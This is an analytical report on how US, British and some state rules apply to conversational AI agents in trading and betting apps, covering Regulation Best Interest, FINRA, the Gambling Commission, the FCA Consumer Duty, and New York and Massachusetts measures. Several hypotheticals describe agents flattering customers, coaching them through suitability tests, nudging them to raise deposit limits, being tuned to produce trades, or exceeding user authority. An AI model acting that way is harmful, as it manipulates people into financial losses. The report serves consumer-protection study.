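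Industry groups and the two dissenting commissioners objected that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets and calculators. They also argued that existing duties dealt with conflicts, that the SEC was abandoning its long reliance on disclosure, and that firms would drop useful tools to avoid the cost of checking them. The objection to the definition was strong, since almost any financial software predicts something and almost any business considers its own interest. The SEC could have met it by covering only systems that adapt to individual customers. The argument about existing duties was weaker, because most of those duties apply only once a firm makes a recommendation.

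Robinhood (2023) defended its tools in comments on a different proposal, from state regulators, writing that access at any hour lets customers decide on their own schedule. That is a reasonable defence of an app that customers open when they choose, but it is less convincing for an agent that contacts them first.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins. It would have to issue a new proposal to adopt such a rule. The withdrawal did not change brokers' duties, because the rule had never taken effect.

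### When an agent's reply becomes a recommendation

The main federal protection is therefore Regulation Best Interest. Wendlandt lists its four requirements. A broker must disclose its conflicts, take reasonable care that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, keep written policies for dealing with conflicts, and keep policies for complying with the rule as a whole. The duty of care also covers a series of recommendations, so an agent that suggested one sensible trade every day could break the rule if the trades were excessive taken together.

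The section on conflicts has a gap for AI agents. It requires brokers to reduce incentives, such as a salesperson's bonus, that might lead "a natural person" at the firm to put the firm's interests or their own ahead of the customer's. An agent tuned to produce trades has a similar bias but is not a natural person, so the duty to reduce the incentive does not clearly apply. The broker would still have to disclose or eliminate the conflict, and could not put its own interests ahead of the customer's.

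US securities rules don't define a recommendation exactly. The SEC kept an approach that FINRA's predecessor, NASD, set out for online brokers in 2001. Regulators ask whether a customer could reasonably take a broker's message as a call to action, and whether it would reasonably influence the customer to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. Neither a disclaimer nor the fact that software wrote the message determines whether it is a recommendation.

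NASD's examples resemble what agents now do. NASD did not consider a search tool to be making a recommendation if the customer controlled the search. The recommendations included securities that a tool selected for a customer to buy based on age, finances and risk tolerance, and a suggestion that a broker sent after analysing the customer's past activity. The table applies this reasoning to three replies about invented companies.

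| Agent's reply | Probably a recommendation? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Norwell shares fell 6% today after the company cut its forecast." | No | The agent sends it unprompted to someone likely to act on it |
| "These five companies look best, with Norwell first." | Yes, if the agent chose what "best" means | The customer set the criteria and can change them |
| "You have $1,000 in cash. I've prepared an order for 40 Norwell shares at $25." | Yes, if the agent chose the stock or the amount | The customer had already specified both |

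A factual reply is the safest, but an agent can still mislead by leaving facts out. If Norwell's share price fell 6% today and its debts doubled last year, a customer who hears only about the fall may think the stock is a bargain. Each of the agent's sentences would pass a check for accuracy, and a regulator would have to read the whole conversation to see a call to action.

Whether the ranked list is a recommendation depends on who chose the criteria. A Cortex search using criteria the customer sets is close to NASD's search tool. But when he asks for "good dividend stocks", the model chooses the criteria, and if it also takes his holdings into account, the list looks much more like a recommendation, regardless of the disclosure at the bottom.

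A prepared order is not always a recommendation. A customer who types "buy 40 Norwell shares" has made every decision, and the agent only records them, as a form would. But when the agent chooses the stock, calculates the amount from the customer's cash and adds a button to place the order, this seems to be a call to action. Having to tap the button does not change this, because customers of human brokers also had to agree to a trade before it became their order.

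Agreement with the customer's own idea is harder to classify as a recommendation. Suppose a customer writes that he wants to put all his savings into Norwell, and the agent answers that he has clearly done his homework. The praise might well make him surer of a decision he would otherwise have reconsidered. But he named the stock and the agent suggested no action, so a broker could argue that this was not a recommendation, and it might win. Regulation Best Interest therefore gives uncertain protection against a sycophantic agent, even a very persuasive one.

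The rule also covers only securities. Many crypto assets and event contracts fall outside it, although Robinhood earns a good deal from both and its agents can already trade crypto. The rule binds brokers but not the developers of outside agents. If a customer connects ChatGPT to a Robinhood account and ChatGPT picks a stock, Robinhood can say that it made no recommendation, and OpenAI is not the customer's broker. Whether OpenAI would count as an investment adviser in that case is unsettled.

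### Duties that apply without a recommendation

FINRA's communications rule is broader. Brokers' written messages to customers must be fair and balanced, and brokers may not make exaggerated claims or promises. An agent that answered a question about covered calls by mentioning only the payment the customer would receive, and not the risks, might break the rule even if it recommended nothing.

The rule is awkward to apply to conversations, however. A message that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days generally needs a senior employee's approval before use. A message to fewer people usually doesn't, although the firm must have a system for reviewing it. An agent may write a million different replies in a month, each to one customer. A persuasive reply composed for one person would not need prior approval, even though a stock sentence the agent repeats to 26 people would.

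Brokers must also supervise their business. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, says that the rules on supervision, communications, records and fair dealing can apply to generative AI. The supervision rule may be the easiest to enforce. A regulator could show that an agent had repeatedly encouraged inexperienced customers to borrow and that the broker had no reasonable system for noticing, without having to prove that any reply was a recommendation or caused a particular trade. Massachusetts eventually relied on much the same argument about Robinhood's app.

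Records would make such a case easier to prove. Brokers generally have to keep business communications for three years, and the FINRA chapter suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version produced them. An investigator could then compare what an agent told a thousand customers with what each of them bought, which is impossible with a human broker's unrecorded phone calls.

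### What FINRA and the SEC have said about agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the user's authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. It also warned that an agent could make decisions that harm investors if its reward function, the measure of success that a developer trains it to maximise, is badly designed. For example, an agent might learn to produce trades. The list does not include risks from flattery or a warm persona.

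The chapter suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track what it does and how to restrict its actions. In January 2026, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described the kinds of agent that brokers were beginning to explore in a post titled *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, including agents that converse with people and others that devise strategies and carry out trades. The post creates no new legal requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that Ruppert also invited brokers to describe how they were using the technology.

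In its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA warns that AI agents can drift beyond their intended tasks and that one invented fact can lead to further errors. A quarter of brokers had told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). That is roughly 800 of the about 3,200 firms FINRA supervises.

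FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. Robinhood's trading agents need the trading access that the last safeguard would deny. FINRA may have been thinking mainly of agents that a broker's own staff use, and its suggestions are not binding. Still, a broker that lets agents trade for customers should expect examiners to ask why it chose a different approach.

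The SEC has issued no rule for agents in trading apps. A-Team Insight reported that its examiners emphasised mobile trading and digital engagement with retail customers in their 2025 priorities, but shifted towards market structure in their 2026 priorities. Foley's *SEC Releases Its 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025) notes that examiners also planned to look at automated recommendations, whether firms described their AI accurately and how they supervised it.

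The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2027, published in October 2026, include defences against cyberattacks that use "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Reviews under Regulation Best Interest will concentrate on advice about account types and moving retirement savings, on whether brokers consider reasonable alternatives, and on costs (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). None of these topics is specific to chatbots, but an examiner reviewing whether a broker considered reasonable alternatives could ask why an agent showed a customer only a few of the available options, as Cortex does with covered calls.

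That same month, the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, as The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported. Firms therefore have to work out for themselves how the existing rules apply. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked Atkins for more detail. They say agentic trading at retail brokers "raises serious questions for investor protection" and for the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

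### Enforcement against conversational agents

None of the cases against Robinhood concerned a conversational agent, and no US securities regulator appears to have brought a public case against a broker because its agent encouraged a customer to take risk. The SEC has penalized firms for false claims about their use of AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over such claims, but neither case dealt with anything an AI system had said.

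The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents are harmless. Robinhood's agents began placing trades only in May 2026, and Massachusetts took more than three years to settle a case about features that anyone could see on a phone. Only the customer and the broker that keeps the records can see an agent's encouragement. A customer who lost money after a friendly chat with an agent might blame the market or himself and not think to complain about the agent.

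## British rules on gambling and retail finance

In the US, much of a broker's responsibility for its AI agent depends on whether a reply counts as a recommendation, but British rules rely less on that distinction. The Gambling Commission, which licenses sportsbooks and online casinos, requires them to watch each customer for signs of harm. The FCA, the financial regulator, requires brokerages and other financial firms to aim for good outcomes for their customers, whether or not they give advice. Both regulators wrote their main rules before firms had conversational agents, but the rules cover much of what an agent does.

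### The duty to identify, act and evaluate

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, which applies to most online gambling licences, requires operators to identify customers who may be coming to harm, act to reduce that harm, and evaluate whether the action worked. Operators must monitor each account from the day it opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator: the amount spent, patterns of spending, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, contact the customer starts, use of tools such as deposit limits, and signs in the account, such as frequent changes of payment method.

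Suppose Tom, aged 24, joins a large British sportsbook. His net deposits (what he pays in minus what he takes out) are £100 in April, £400 in May, £900 in June and £1,500 in July.

1. When Tom registers or makes his first deposit, the operator asks him to set a financial limit. He chooses £500 a month.
2. In May, his net deposits pass £150 within 30 days. The operator has to check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy or unpaid court judgments. It finds none.
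3. In June, he raises his limit twice and often bets after midnight. The operator has to respond, perhaps with a message suggesting a lower limit, and then check whether he changed his behaviour.
4. In early July, he writes in the app's chat that he has lost his job and needs to win his money back. If this meets the operator's definition of a strong indicator of harm, an automated process must stop marketing to him and block new bonuses. An employee must review the decision, and Tom can contest it.
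5. If he keeps depositing, the operator has to go further, for example by imposing a limit itself. If necessary, it must close his account.

The Commission lets each operator define a strong indicator in its own procedures. An operator with a very demanding definition could keep sending Tom bonuses for weeks. The Commission could penalise it afterwards, but Tom would already have lost the money. Operators also break the rules. The Commission found that Octopus Game Limited failed to comply with parts of this duty between September 2024 and August 2025.

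Several examples in the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) start with a conversation, so they are easy to apply to an AI agent. If a customer mentions a bereavement in a chat and describes its effect on his gambling, the operator should review his account for other signs of harm and make sure he has suitable limits. In one enforcement case, an operator kept offering bonuses to a customer who had said they were struggling with gambling and had recently been bereaved. An AI agent that offered condolences and then put together the customer's next bet would repeat that mistake.

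The guidance also lists unusual trust, a high appetite for risk and inexperience with complicated bets as possible signs of vulnerability, and suggests limiting complex products for new customers. An agent that assembled a six-part accumulator (the British term for a parlay) for a customer on their first day would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

A British operator could reject a particular model for predicting problem gambling, as DraftKings did, but it would still need a system that flags harm promptly. It would also have to be able to show the Commission how it had evaluated that system, and the Commission gives trials as an example of how to do this. British operators should therefore have some evidence on which messages lead customers to cut back, though they don't have to publish it.

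VIP schemes have had extra controls since October 2020. Before making a customer a VIP, an operator must check that they can afford their spending, look for signs of harm, and verify their identity, occupation and source of funds. A senior executive must be accountable for the scheme. In Britain, an operator should at least have questioned a betting record like that of the ProPublica reporter Jake Pearson before making him a VIP. These controls concern the customer and the scheme, so an operator could presumably let an AI agent do a VIP host's work once a customer had passed the checks.

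### Limits on stakes, deposits and marketing

Some British limits apply even to customers who show no signs of harm. According to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*, the maximum stake on an online slot game has been £5 since 9 April 2025, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since 21 May 2025. The Commission also requires at least 2.5 seconds between spins, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. If the operator kept 5% of stakes, a customer playing continuously at that speed would lose an average of £360 an hour at £5 a spin, or £144 at £2.

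However persuasive an agent is, it cannot get a customer past such a limit. But the limit covers only slots. The law would let Tom, who can't stake more than £2 on a spin, bet £500 on a football match, so the limit would have little effect on an agent like FanDuel's AceAI.

Customers choose their own deposit limits. According to Bird & Bird's *Gambling Commission consultation response*, operators must include a limit-setting step from 31 October 2025. The customer types an amount into an empty box, so the operator can't nudge him with a menu that starts at £1,000. If he later wants a higher limit, he has to wait 24 hours and then confirm the change. An AI agent could easily weaken this safeguard by reminding him to confirm, although operators could also have the agent ask why he wanted a higher limit.

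According to AlienWP's *UK Gambling Commission extends deposit limit deadline to September 2026*, gambling operators had until 30 September 2026, three months longer than first planned, to adopt a standard kind of deposit limit that counts all deposits and ignores withdrawals. Under a £500 monthly limit of this kind, a customer who deposits £500 and withdraws £300 can't deposit again that month. A limit on net deposits would let them deposit another £300.

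Since 1 May 2025, the Gambling Commission has also let online customers choose which direct marketing they receive, by product and by channel. A customer can, for example, accept emails about sports betting but refuse texts about casino games. An agent's unprompted message would presumably need the same consent. It is less clear whether an agent needs consent to mention a casino game when a customer asks about Saturday's match.

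Gambling companies can't offer bonuses that combine products, such as free slot spins for placing a football bet. A government minister told MPs that this ban took effect in January 2026, and that such offers were often confusing and led customers into riskier gambling, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Advertising Debate* (2026).

CMS reports that the same reform caps wagering requirements, the amount a customer must stake before he can withdraw a bonus, at ten times the bonus. A customer with a £10 bonus now has to stake at most £100, which costs him £5 on average if the operator keeps 5% of stakes. A requirement of forty times would have cost him £20, twice the bonus. The cap helps protect customers from an agent that describes every bonus as free money, because the bonus is less likely to leave them worse off.

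### Financial risk assessments

A sportsbook can see a customer's bets but not their unpaid bills. In July 2026, the Gambling Commission announced financial risk assessments to fill that gap (*Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*). When a customer's net deposits pass a threshold, the operator will get information from a credit reference agency. This will not affect the customer's credit score, and the operator will usually not ask them for documents.

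| Stage | Customers aged 25 or over | Customers under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | More than £5,000 in 24 hours | More than £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | More than £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Under the final thresholds, Tom would have an assessment in July, when his deposits over 90 days passed £2,000. Under the first-stage thresholds, he would have one only if he deposited more than £2,500 in a single day. The first stage will catch sudden binges but miss someone who loses £1,500 every month on a salary of £2,000. The Commission expects fewer than 0.5% of customers to exceed £5,000 in a day, and fewer than 3% of accounts to need an assessment once the system is complete.

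In July, the Commission had not set a start date for the first stage, which will cover only the largest operators, or the thresholds between the first and final stages. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission promised MPs the full evidence and methods in a consultation response that autumn.

The assessment gives an overall risk rating and shows whether the customer has defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt management plan (Rhodes, 2026, *Financial risk assessments update*). Operators may not use this information for commercial purposes. An agent could therefore use it to suggest a lower limit, but using it to decide which customers to offer a bonus would break the rules. There is no such blanket ban on using the operator's own betting records, the kind of data on which DraftKings based its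 elasticity score.

The Commission will not penalise operators in the early stages merely for failing to act on an assessment, but their older duties still apply. If an operator learned that a customer had missed several loan payments and was also betting all night, it would still have to respond to the betting.

The case for the assessments rests partly on a pilot in which high-spending customers were two to four times as likely as the wider population to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the previous year. These findings don't show that gambling caused the debts, but an operator has good reason to stop sending bonuses to someone in default whatever the cause.

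Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers* reports that the Betting and Gaming Council (BGC), which represents the industry, argues the Commission hasn't shown that the credit data is accurate or consistent enough to use in decisions about individuals. Rhodes concedes that the agencies' records sometimes differ, but says they are most likely to understate a customer's difficulties. If so, the assessments will miss customers in financial difficulty more often than they wrongly flag customers who aren't.

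### The Lords report and the industry's reply

The House of Lords Liaison Committee thinks these measures fall well short. Its report *Gambling Harm* (2026), published in September, estimates that 1.0 to 1.5 million adults in Great Britain have a gambling problem, and recommends a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. The report criticises governments for being far too passive about digital advertising, and says the industry is particularly reliant on a small proportion of high-spending customers.

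An MP told the Commons that an earlier Lords inquiry had found that 60% of the gambling industry's profits came from 5% of customers, who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so (Parallel Parliament, 2025). At those rates, a customer in that group brings in, on average, about 28 times as much profit as one outside it. Rhodes accepts that the new assessments will reduce the industry's revenue, mainly because high spenders in financial difficulty will spend less.

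The industry disputes the estimate of harm. At a June hearing, transcribed in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry* (2026), the consultant Dan Waugh said the Health Survey for England implies about 350,000 problem gamblers. He argued that the Gambling Commission's survey, which produced a figure of 1.4 million, overstates how many people gamble at all. The health survey covers only England, but that explains little of the difference, because adding Scotland and Wales at the same rate would bring its total to roughly 400,000. Waugh added that even 350,000 would be serious.

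Operators have to check that the share of customers they contact is at least as high as the published rate of problem gambling. For a firm with 100,000 customers, a rate of 0.7% would mean contacting at least 700 of them, and a rate of 2.6% (equivalent to roughly 1.4 million adults nationally) would mean at least 2,600. The real numbers would differ because the Commission uses separate rates for each kind of gambling, but the industry still has an interest in which survey the Commission relies on.

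The BGC mainly warns that stricter rules will push customers to unlicensed sites. Its chief executive, Grainne Hurst, told the committee that these sites have no deposit limits or self-exclusion. She said a radio presenter had opened an account and bet as "Little Bo Peep, age six". She also cited an estimate that unlicensed operators spend £800 million to £900 million a year on advertising in Britain, compared with about £1.1 billion for licensed ones.

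These examples show that a customer who leaves a licensed site can lose every protection described above, but not how many customers would leave because of a particular rule. The committee was not persuaded that an advertising ban would drive people away, but Bjoerck (2026), in *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call*, reports the complaint that the committee relied on interviews with state gambling monopolies. The number who would leave probably varies by rule. A wealthy customer might well leave if asked for bank statements, but would be much less likely to leave over a credit check he never notices.

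Vaughan Lewis, another industry witness, said advertising mainly helps firms compete for people who already want to gamble. That argument is weaker for an agent inside an app, because the agent talks to people who have already chosen the sportsbook. It can raise revenue from them only if they bet more, choose bets on which the sportsbook keeps a larger share of the stakes, or stay when they would otherwise have left.

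The government rejected the ban in November, Bjoerck (2026) reported in *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban*. It said a ban would not target those most at risk and could make licensed operators harder to tell from illegal ones. But it agreed to seek wider powers over online gambling advertising, because the Gambling Act restricts what ministers can do.

### The Consumer Duty and high-risk investments

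The FCA's broadest rule for retail firms is the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which means acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm, and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA looks in particular at product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support.

The duty to act in good faith comes closest to a rule on manipulative agents. The FCA gives one example of bad faith as a firm exploiting customers' emotions or behavioural biases to create demand for a product. An agent that responded to a customer's excitement about a rising share with more excitement and then drafted the order could fit that description, even if it recommended nothing. A British broker would therefore find it harder than a US one to argue that praise for a customer's own idea falls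 outside the rules.

The FCA's Consumer Duty doesn't protect customers from every loss. If an investor understands a risky fund, chooses it and loses money, the FCA doesn't necessarily consider that a bad outcome. Customers also can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

The FCA bans firms from marketing high-risk investments such as crypto with incentives, including bonuses for new customers or for referring a friend. The ban took effect in February 2023 and has covered crypto since that October. A person buying crypto from a firm for the first time must also go through several steps.

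1. The firm shows a risk warning, including one addressed to him by name.
2. He states what kind of investor he is. Someone who is neither wealthy nor experienced normally has to declare that he won't put more than 10% of his net assets into high-risk investments. With £10,000, not counting his home and pension, that is £1,000.
3. He answers questions that test whether he understands the product.
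4. He waits at least 24 hours after first asking to invest, and then confirms that he wants to go ahead.

The waiting period stops a new customer from buying a coin as soon as he reads about it, which works against the quick step from idea to action that Robinhood promised with Cortex. But it applies only the first time he buys through each firm, so it doesn't delay someone making his tenth purchase of the night to recover his losses on the other nine. An agent could also undermine the test by coaching the customer through the questions.

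These marketing rules don't cover ordinary listed shares. A broker can still give new customers a free share for opening an account, subject to the Consumer Duty, even though a prize draw increased trading in the FCA's trading-app experiment.

### The FCA's review of AI

The FCA asked one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, sorts AI systems by the role they leave to the human.

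| Human's role | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits |

In this scheme, a Cortex user who submits an order that Cortex drafted is an approver, and a customer who turns off approvals in Robinhood Agents becomes an observer. The scheme, like Phillips's division, indicates little about how much an AI influences customers. For example, the Bayreuth chatbot was only a consultant, but it changed many investors' choices.

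Mills expects AI to help people who get no advice. Only 9% of consumers use traditional advisers, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. He also warns that personalised services could enable personalised manipulation, but he judges the existing framework sound and proposes no special rules for persuasive agents. His seven recommendations include adapting the boundary of what the FCA regulates, monitoring the move to autonomous systems, and using AI to supervise firms. The Consumer Duty would stay unchanged, and the FCA was to review its regulatory boundary within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

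Freshfields (2026) reports that a committee of MPs urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how far senior managers are accountable for harm it causes.

In October, the FCA said it was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). It also published examples of how firms use AI, including how they test results across groups of customers. The examples impose no new requirements, so they only partly answer the MPs' request. The FCA is also working on a framework for agents that act for customers, including how to identify an agent and who is accountable for its actions, but has given no deadline.

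Testing across customer groups could be valuable if firms do it well. In the FCA's trading-app trial, the leaderboard increased trading mainly among people who knew least about investing. A firm that looked only at its average customer would have missed this. Retail Banker International's *Mills Review industry comments* includes the objection that good outcomes become harder to prove as AI makes more of the decisions, and a request for more help from the FCA.

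### What each regime requires of an agent

The gambling rules mostly follow the customer, while the finance rules mostly judge the product, the way the firm describes it and the result.

| Question | Gambling | Retail finance |
|---|---|---|
| What if a customer understands the risk and keeps losing? | The operator must step in if it sees signs of harm | The firm may not have to, unless the harm was foreseeable or he is vulnerable |
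| Can the agent offer a bonus? | Yes, within limits, until there are strong signs of harm | Not for high-risk investments |
| When must a customer wait? | Before a higher deposit limit takes effect | Before a first high-risk investment with a firm |
| Who is responsible for an agent bought from a supplier? | The operator | The financial firm |

If Tom had lost his £2,900 on crypto instead of sport, the exchange would have had to warn him, test his knowledge and make him wait before his first purchase. After that, unlike a betting company, it would not have had to check him against a list of seven indicators, and it would have had no specific duty to stop marketing to him when his deposits tripled. The Consumer Duty would still have required it to monitor customers' outcomes and take care with vulnerable customers, but it would have had more room to decide how.

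A sportsbook's agent therefore has to pass on what customers tell it. Tom's message about losing his job is evidence the operator must use, and the operator would be in breach if the agent replied kindly but didn't flag his account. A brokerage's agent has to give balanced information and leave customers able to make a sensible decision, and the firm needs evidence that it does. Neither regulator limits warmth or flattery, and a sportsbook's agent could encourage a customer for some time before his betting showed any sign of harm.

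The rules are harder to apply to outside agents. If a customer asks ChatGPT which bets to place, the sportsbook still has to monitor his account, because its duty depends on his behaviour, whoever chose the bet. In finance, the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, though it has asked their developers for clear disclaimers. Tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Many customers don't know where the boundary lies. In an FCA-commissioned survey reported by EconoTimes, only 40% of people correctly said that someone who got investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal route to redress.

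## New York, Massachusetts and EU rules aimed at AI persuasion

Unlike the older US and British rules, a few newer measures deal with AI persuasion directly. New York's gambling regulator has proposed banning one use of AI, and the Massachusetts regulator has asked sportsbooks how they use AI. The European Union bans manipulative AI in every industry, but only where it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

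### New York's proposed ban

The New York State Gaming Commission formally proposed two rules on 9 October 2026. One would bar companies from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers, and the other would make sportsbooks identify at-risk bettors and check in with them (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). The AI ban would apply to every gambling licensee in the state, not only sportsbooks (Tupikova, 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*).

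The Commission had published drafts in March, after Governor Kathy Hochul called for stronger safeguards. The March draft would have stopped licensees from using AI to offer a customer personalised promotions or to suggest wagers or amounts to bet, Gaming Intelligence reported. It exempted AI that monitors betting for signs of a gambling problem, according to Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*.

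New York generally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so the Commission could adopt this one in December at the earliest, and it may revise the text first. The Commission's chair, Brian O'Dwyer, said the industry was "on notice" and that if the industry failed to find its own solution, it might not like the Commission's. Pearson reported that a leading advocate dismissed the proposals as "the appearance of reform".

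The ban seems aimed at systems like DraftKings' elasticity score, which predicted how customers would respond to promotions. Whether the ban would stop such systems depends on what counts as AI. A marketing department could approximate the score with a simple spreadsheet formula, which would pick out many of the same customers but would be legal if the ban covers only machine learning.

### Whether the ban covers a requested parlay

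FanDuel's AceAI does not propose bets unprompted, but the March wording of the ban may still cover it. If a customer names two players and what each must do, though, AceAI only finds and combines the bets. The customer has made every choice, so it would be hard to call the result a suggested wager.

When a customer types "build me a parlay for Sunday", the agent chooses the games, players and outcomes, so it is suggesting a bet even though he asked for one. It comes even closer to what the draft prohibits if it also fills in a $20 stake or asks whether he wants to add a third player for a bigger payout.

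FanDuel could argue that the ban is meant for marketing a company sends, not answers to questions. It could also argue that "personalised" applies to wagers as well as promotions, in which case an agent could offer the same Sunday parlay to everyone who asked. The Commission could settle both points in the final rule. An exception for requests would be easy to exploit, though, because a sportsbook could put a "Build me a parlay" button on its home screen so that every suggestion began with a request.

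The ban would also not cover the agent's persona. An agent that tells a customer "you really know your basketball" has not offered a promotion or suggested a bet, even if the compliment makes the customer stake more. Because the rule applies to gambling licensees, it would not clearly cover a brokerage whose agent discusses event contracts on basketball games.

### Flagging bettors at risk

The second rule would effectively adopt New Jersey's guidelines for spotting at-risk bettors. New Jersey has since turned those guidelines into binding regulation with ten triggers (Tupikova, 2026, *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory*). New York's March draft had eleven triggers.

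- **Money:** depositing more than $10,000 in 24 hours or $100,000 in three months, betting more than $1 million in three months, or depositing from more than two sources in 24 hours.
- **Safety tools:** visiting the self-exclusion page three times in 30 days without finishing, starting a second cool-off within 45 days of the last one, or raising limits three times in seven days without lowering them.
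- **Play:** cancelling three withdrawals in ten days, spending at least 50% more time in the app than in the previous two weeks, ending two sessions in a week with less than $1, or ending two sessions in a week in which the total bet kept rising.

Under the draft, the operator would first send the customer information about safer gambling. If the signs continued, the customer would have to watch a video, and after that the operator would suspend his account until he had spoken to its responsible gaming lead. The operator could then close the account. The lead would also keep a list of at-risk customers and make sure they received no direct advertising.

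The deposit triggers are very high. Britain plans a financial check when a customer aged 25 or over deposits a net £3,000 in 90 days, about 4% of New York's $100,000. If her lawsuit is accurate, DraftKings customer Kavita Fischer would have reached New York's threshold, but only after depositing $100,000. Another customer, Joe Early, lost an average of around $12,500 every three months, so he might never have reached it.

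The triggers based on play could flag people with less money. Pearson, the customer ProPublica described, raised his bets after losses and might well have set off the last trigger. But DraftKings says it already follows New Jersey's thresholds, and it still made him a VIP. The advertising ban would probably have helped him more than the video, because DraftKings showed him a video and then kept sending him promotions.

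Operators would also keep some leeway over whether to intervene, according to *New York Wants Sportsbooks To Pursue You More Sustainably*, a sharply critical article on a site about gambling harm. They might have to record why they decided that a customer was not at risk and keep those records for seven years. The Commission could then check the decisions, but too late to help the customer.

None of the eleven triggers concerns what a customer writes in a chat, whereas operators in Britain have to monitor contact from the customer as one of their indicators. In New York, an operator would also have to respond to any other behaviour that it identified as problematic, which could include a message such as "I need to win my rent back".

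### The Massachusetts review

Massachusetts's customer data rules already prohibit sportsbooks from using that data to promote or encourage specific wagers or offers through an algorithm "known or reasonably expected" to make the platform more addictive, according to Regulatory Oversight. The Gaming Commission's Investigations and Enforcement Bureau enforces the prohibition.

This rule is narrower than New York's proposal because it depends on the system's effect. An operator could send an AI-tailored bonus as long as it had no good reason to expect the system to make the platform more addictive. An elasticity score predicts losses, and a customer can lose more without becoming addicted, so a high score would not by itself show a breach. The rule also discourages sportsbooks from studying whether their agents are addictive, since what they learn may make an agent illegal and without a study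 they can say they did not know. The words "reasonably expected" limit that excuse, but the regulator would still need evidence of what a sensible operator should have foreseen.

The Commission began a wider review in September 2026, after The New York Times reported on DraftKings' customer scoring. Commissioner Paul Brodeur called the Times report disturbing but noted that all kinds of consumer businesses use similar technology, according to the Taiwanese news report *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估* (方, 2026). He also said that Massachusetts was one of the few states, perhaps the only one, whose gambling rules mention AI.

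On 9 October, the Commission wrote to every licensed sports betting operator in the state and asked for detailed answers by 3 November. Mullan (2026), in *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks*, reports that the letter contained itemised questions so that operators could not reply with general statements. The letter defined AI and automated decision-making as any software that uses data, statistical methods or machine learning to find patterns, make recommendations or influence decisions. It listed decisions about promotions, marketing, responsible gambling, fraud and customers' accounts.

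That definition would include the spreadsheet that New York's ban might not cover. It also covers systems whose output a person reviews, so an operator would have to describe a score that a VIP host uses only to choose whom to call. It clearly includes a conversational agent that assembles parlays.

Answering was voluntary, however, and the Commission promised to keep the replies confidential and use them to develop its policy on AI. Confidentiality may have made operators more candid, but it prevents customers and researchers from checking the answers. An operator that has tested promotions on random groups of customers could tell the Commission how much the promotions increased customers' losses, but the public may learn the result only if the Commission later cites it to justify a rule.

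The Commission had already commissioned research from the International Gaming Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and set up a working group on AI. In *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response Research Report Presentation*, the institute's Kasra Ghaharian described one study that used focus groups to identify uses of AI and ethical concerns, and another that examined the evidence for the behavioural markers operators use to detect harm. The second study matters for rules like New York's because a trigger protects people only if it identifies those who are actually in trouble.

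### The SAFE Bet Act

A federal bill, the SAFE Bet Act, would go further than either state. Senator Blumenthal and Representative Tonko reintroduced it in March 2025. It would set national minimum standards for sports betting and stop sportsbooks from using AI to track customers' betting, create promotions for individuals, or create products such as microbets, which are quick bets on events like the next pitch.

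The ban on tracking addresses the problem more directly than a ban on offers, because a company can't score customers without tracking what they do. But models that detect problem gambling use the same records, so the ban would stop them too unless it made an exception for them.

The bill has not become law. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

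### The EU's ban on manipulation

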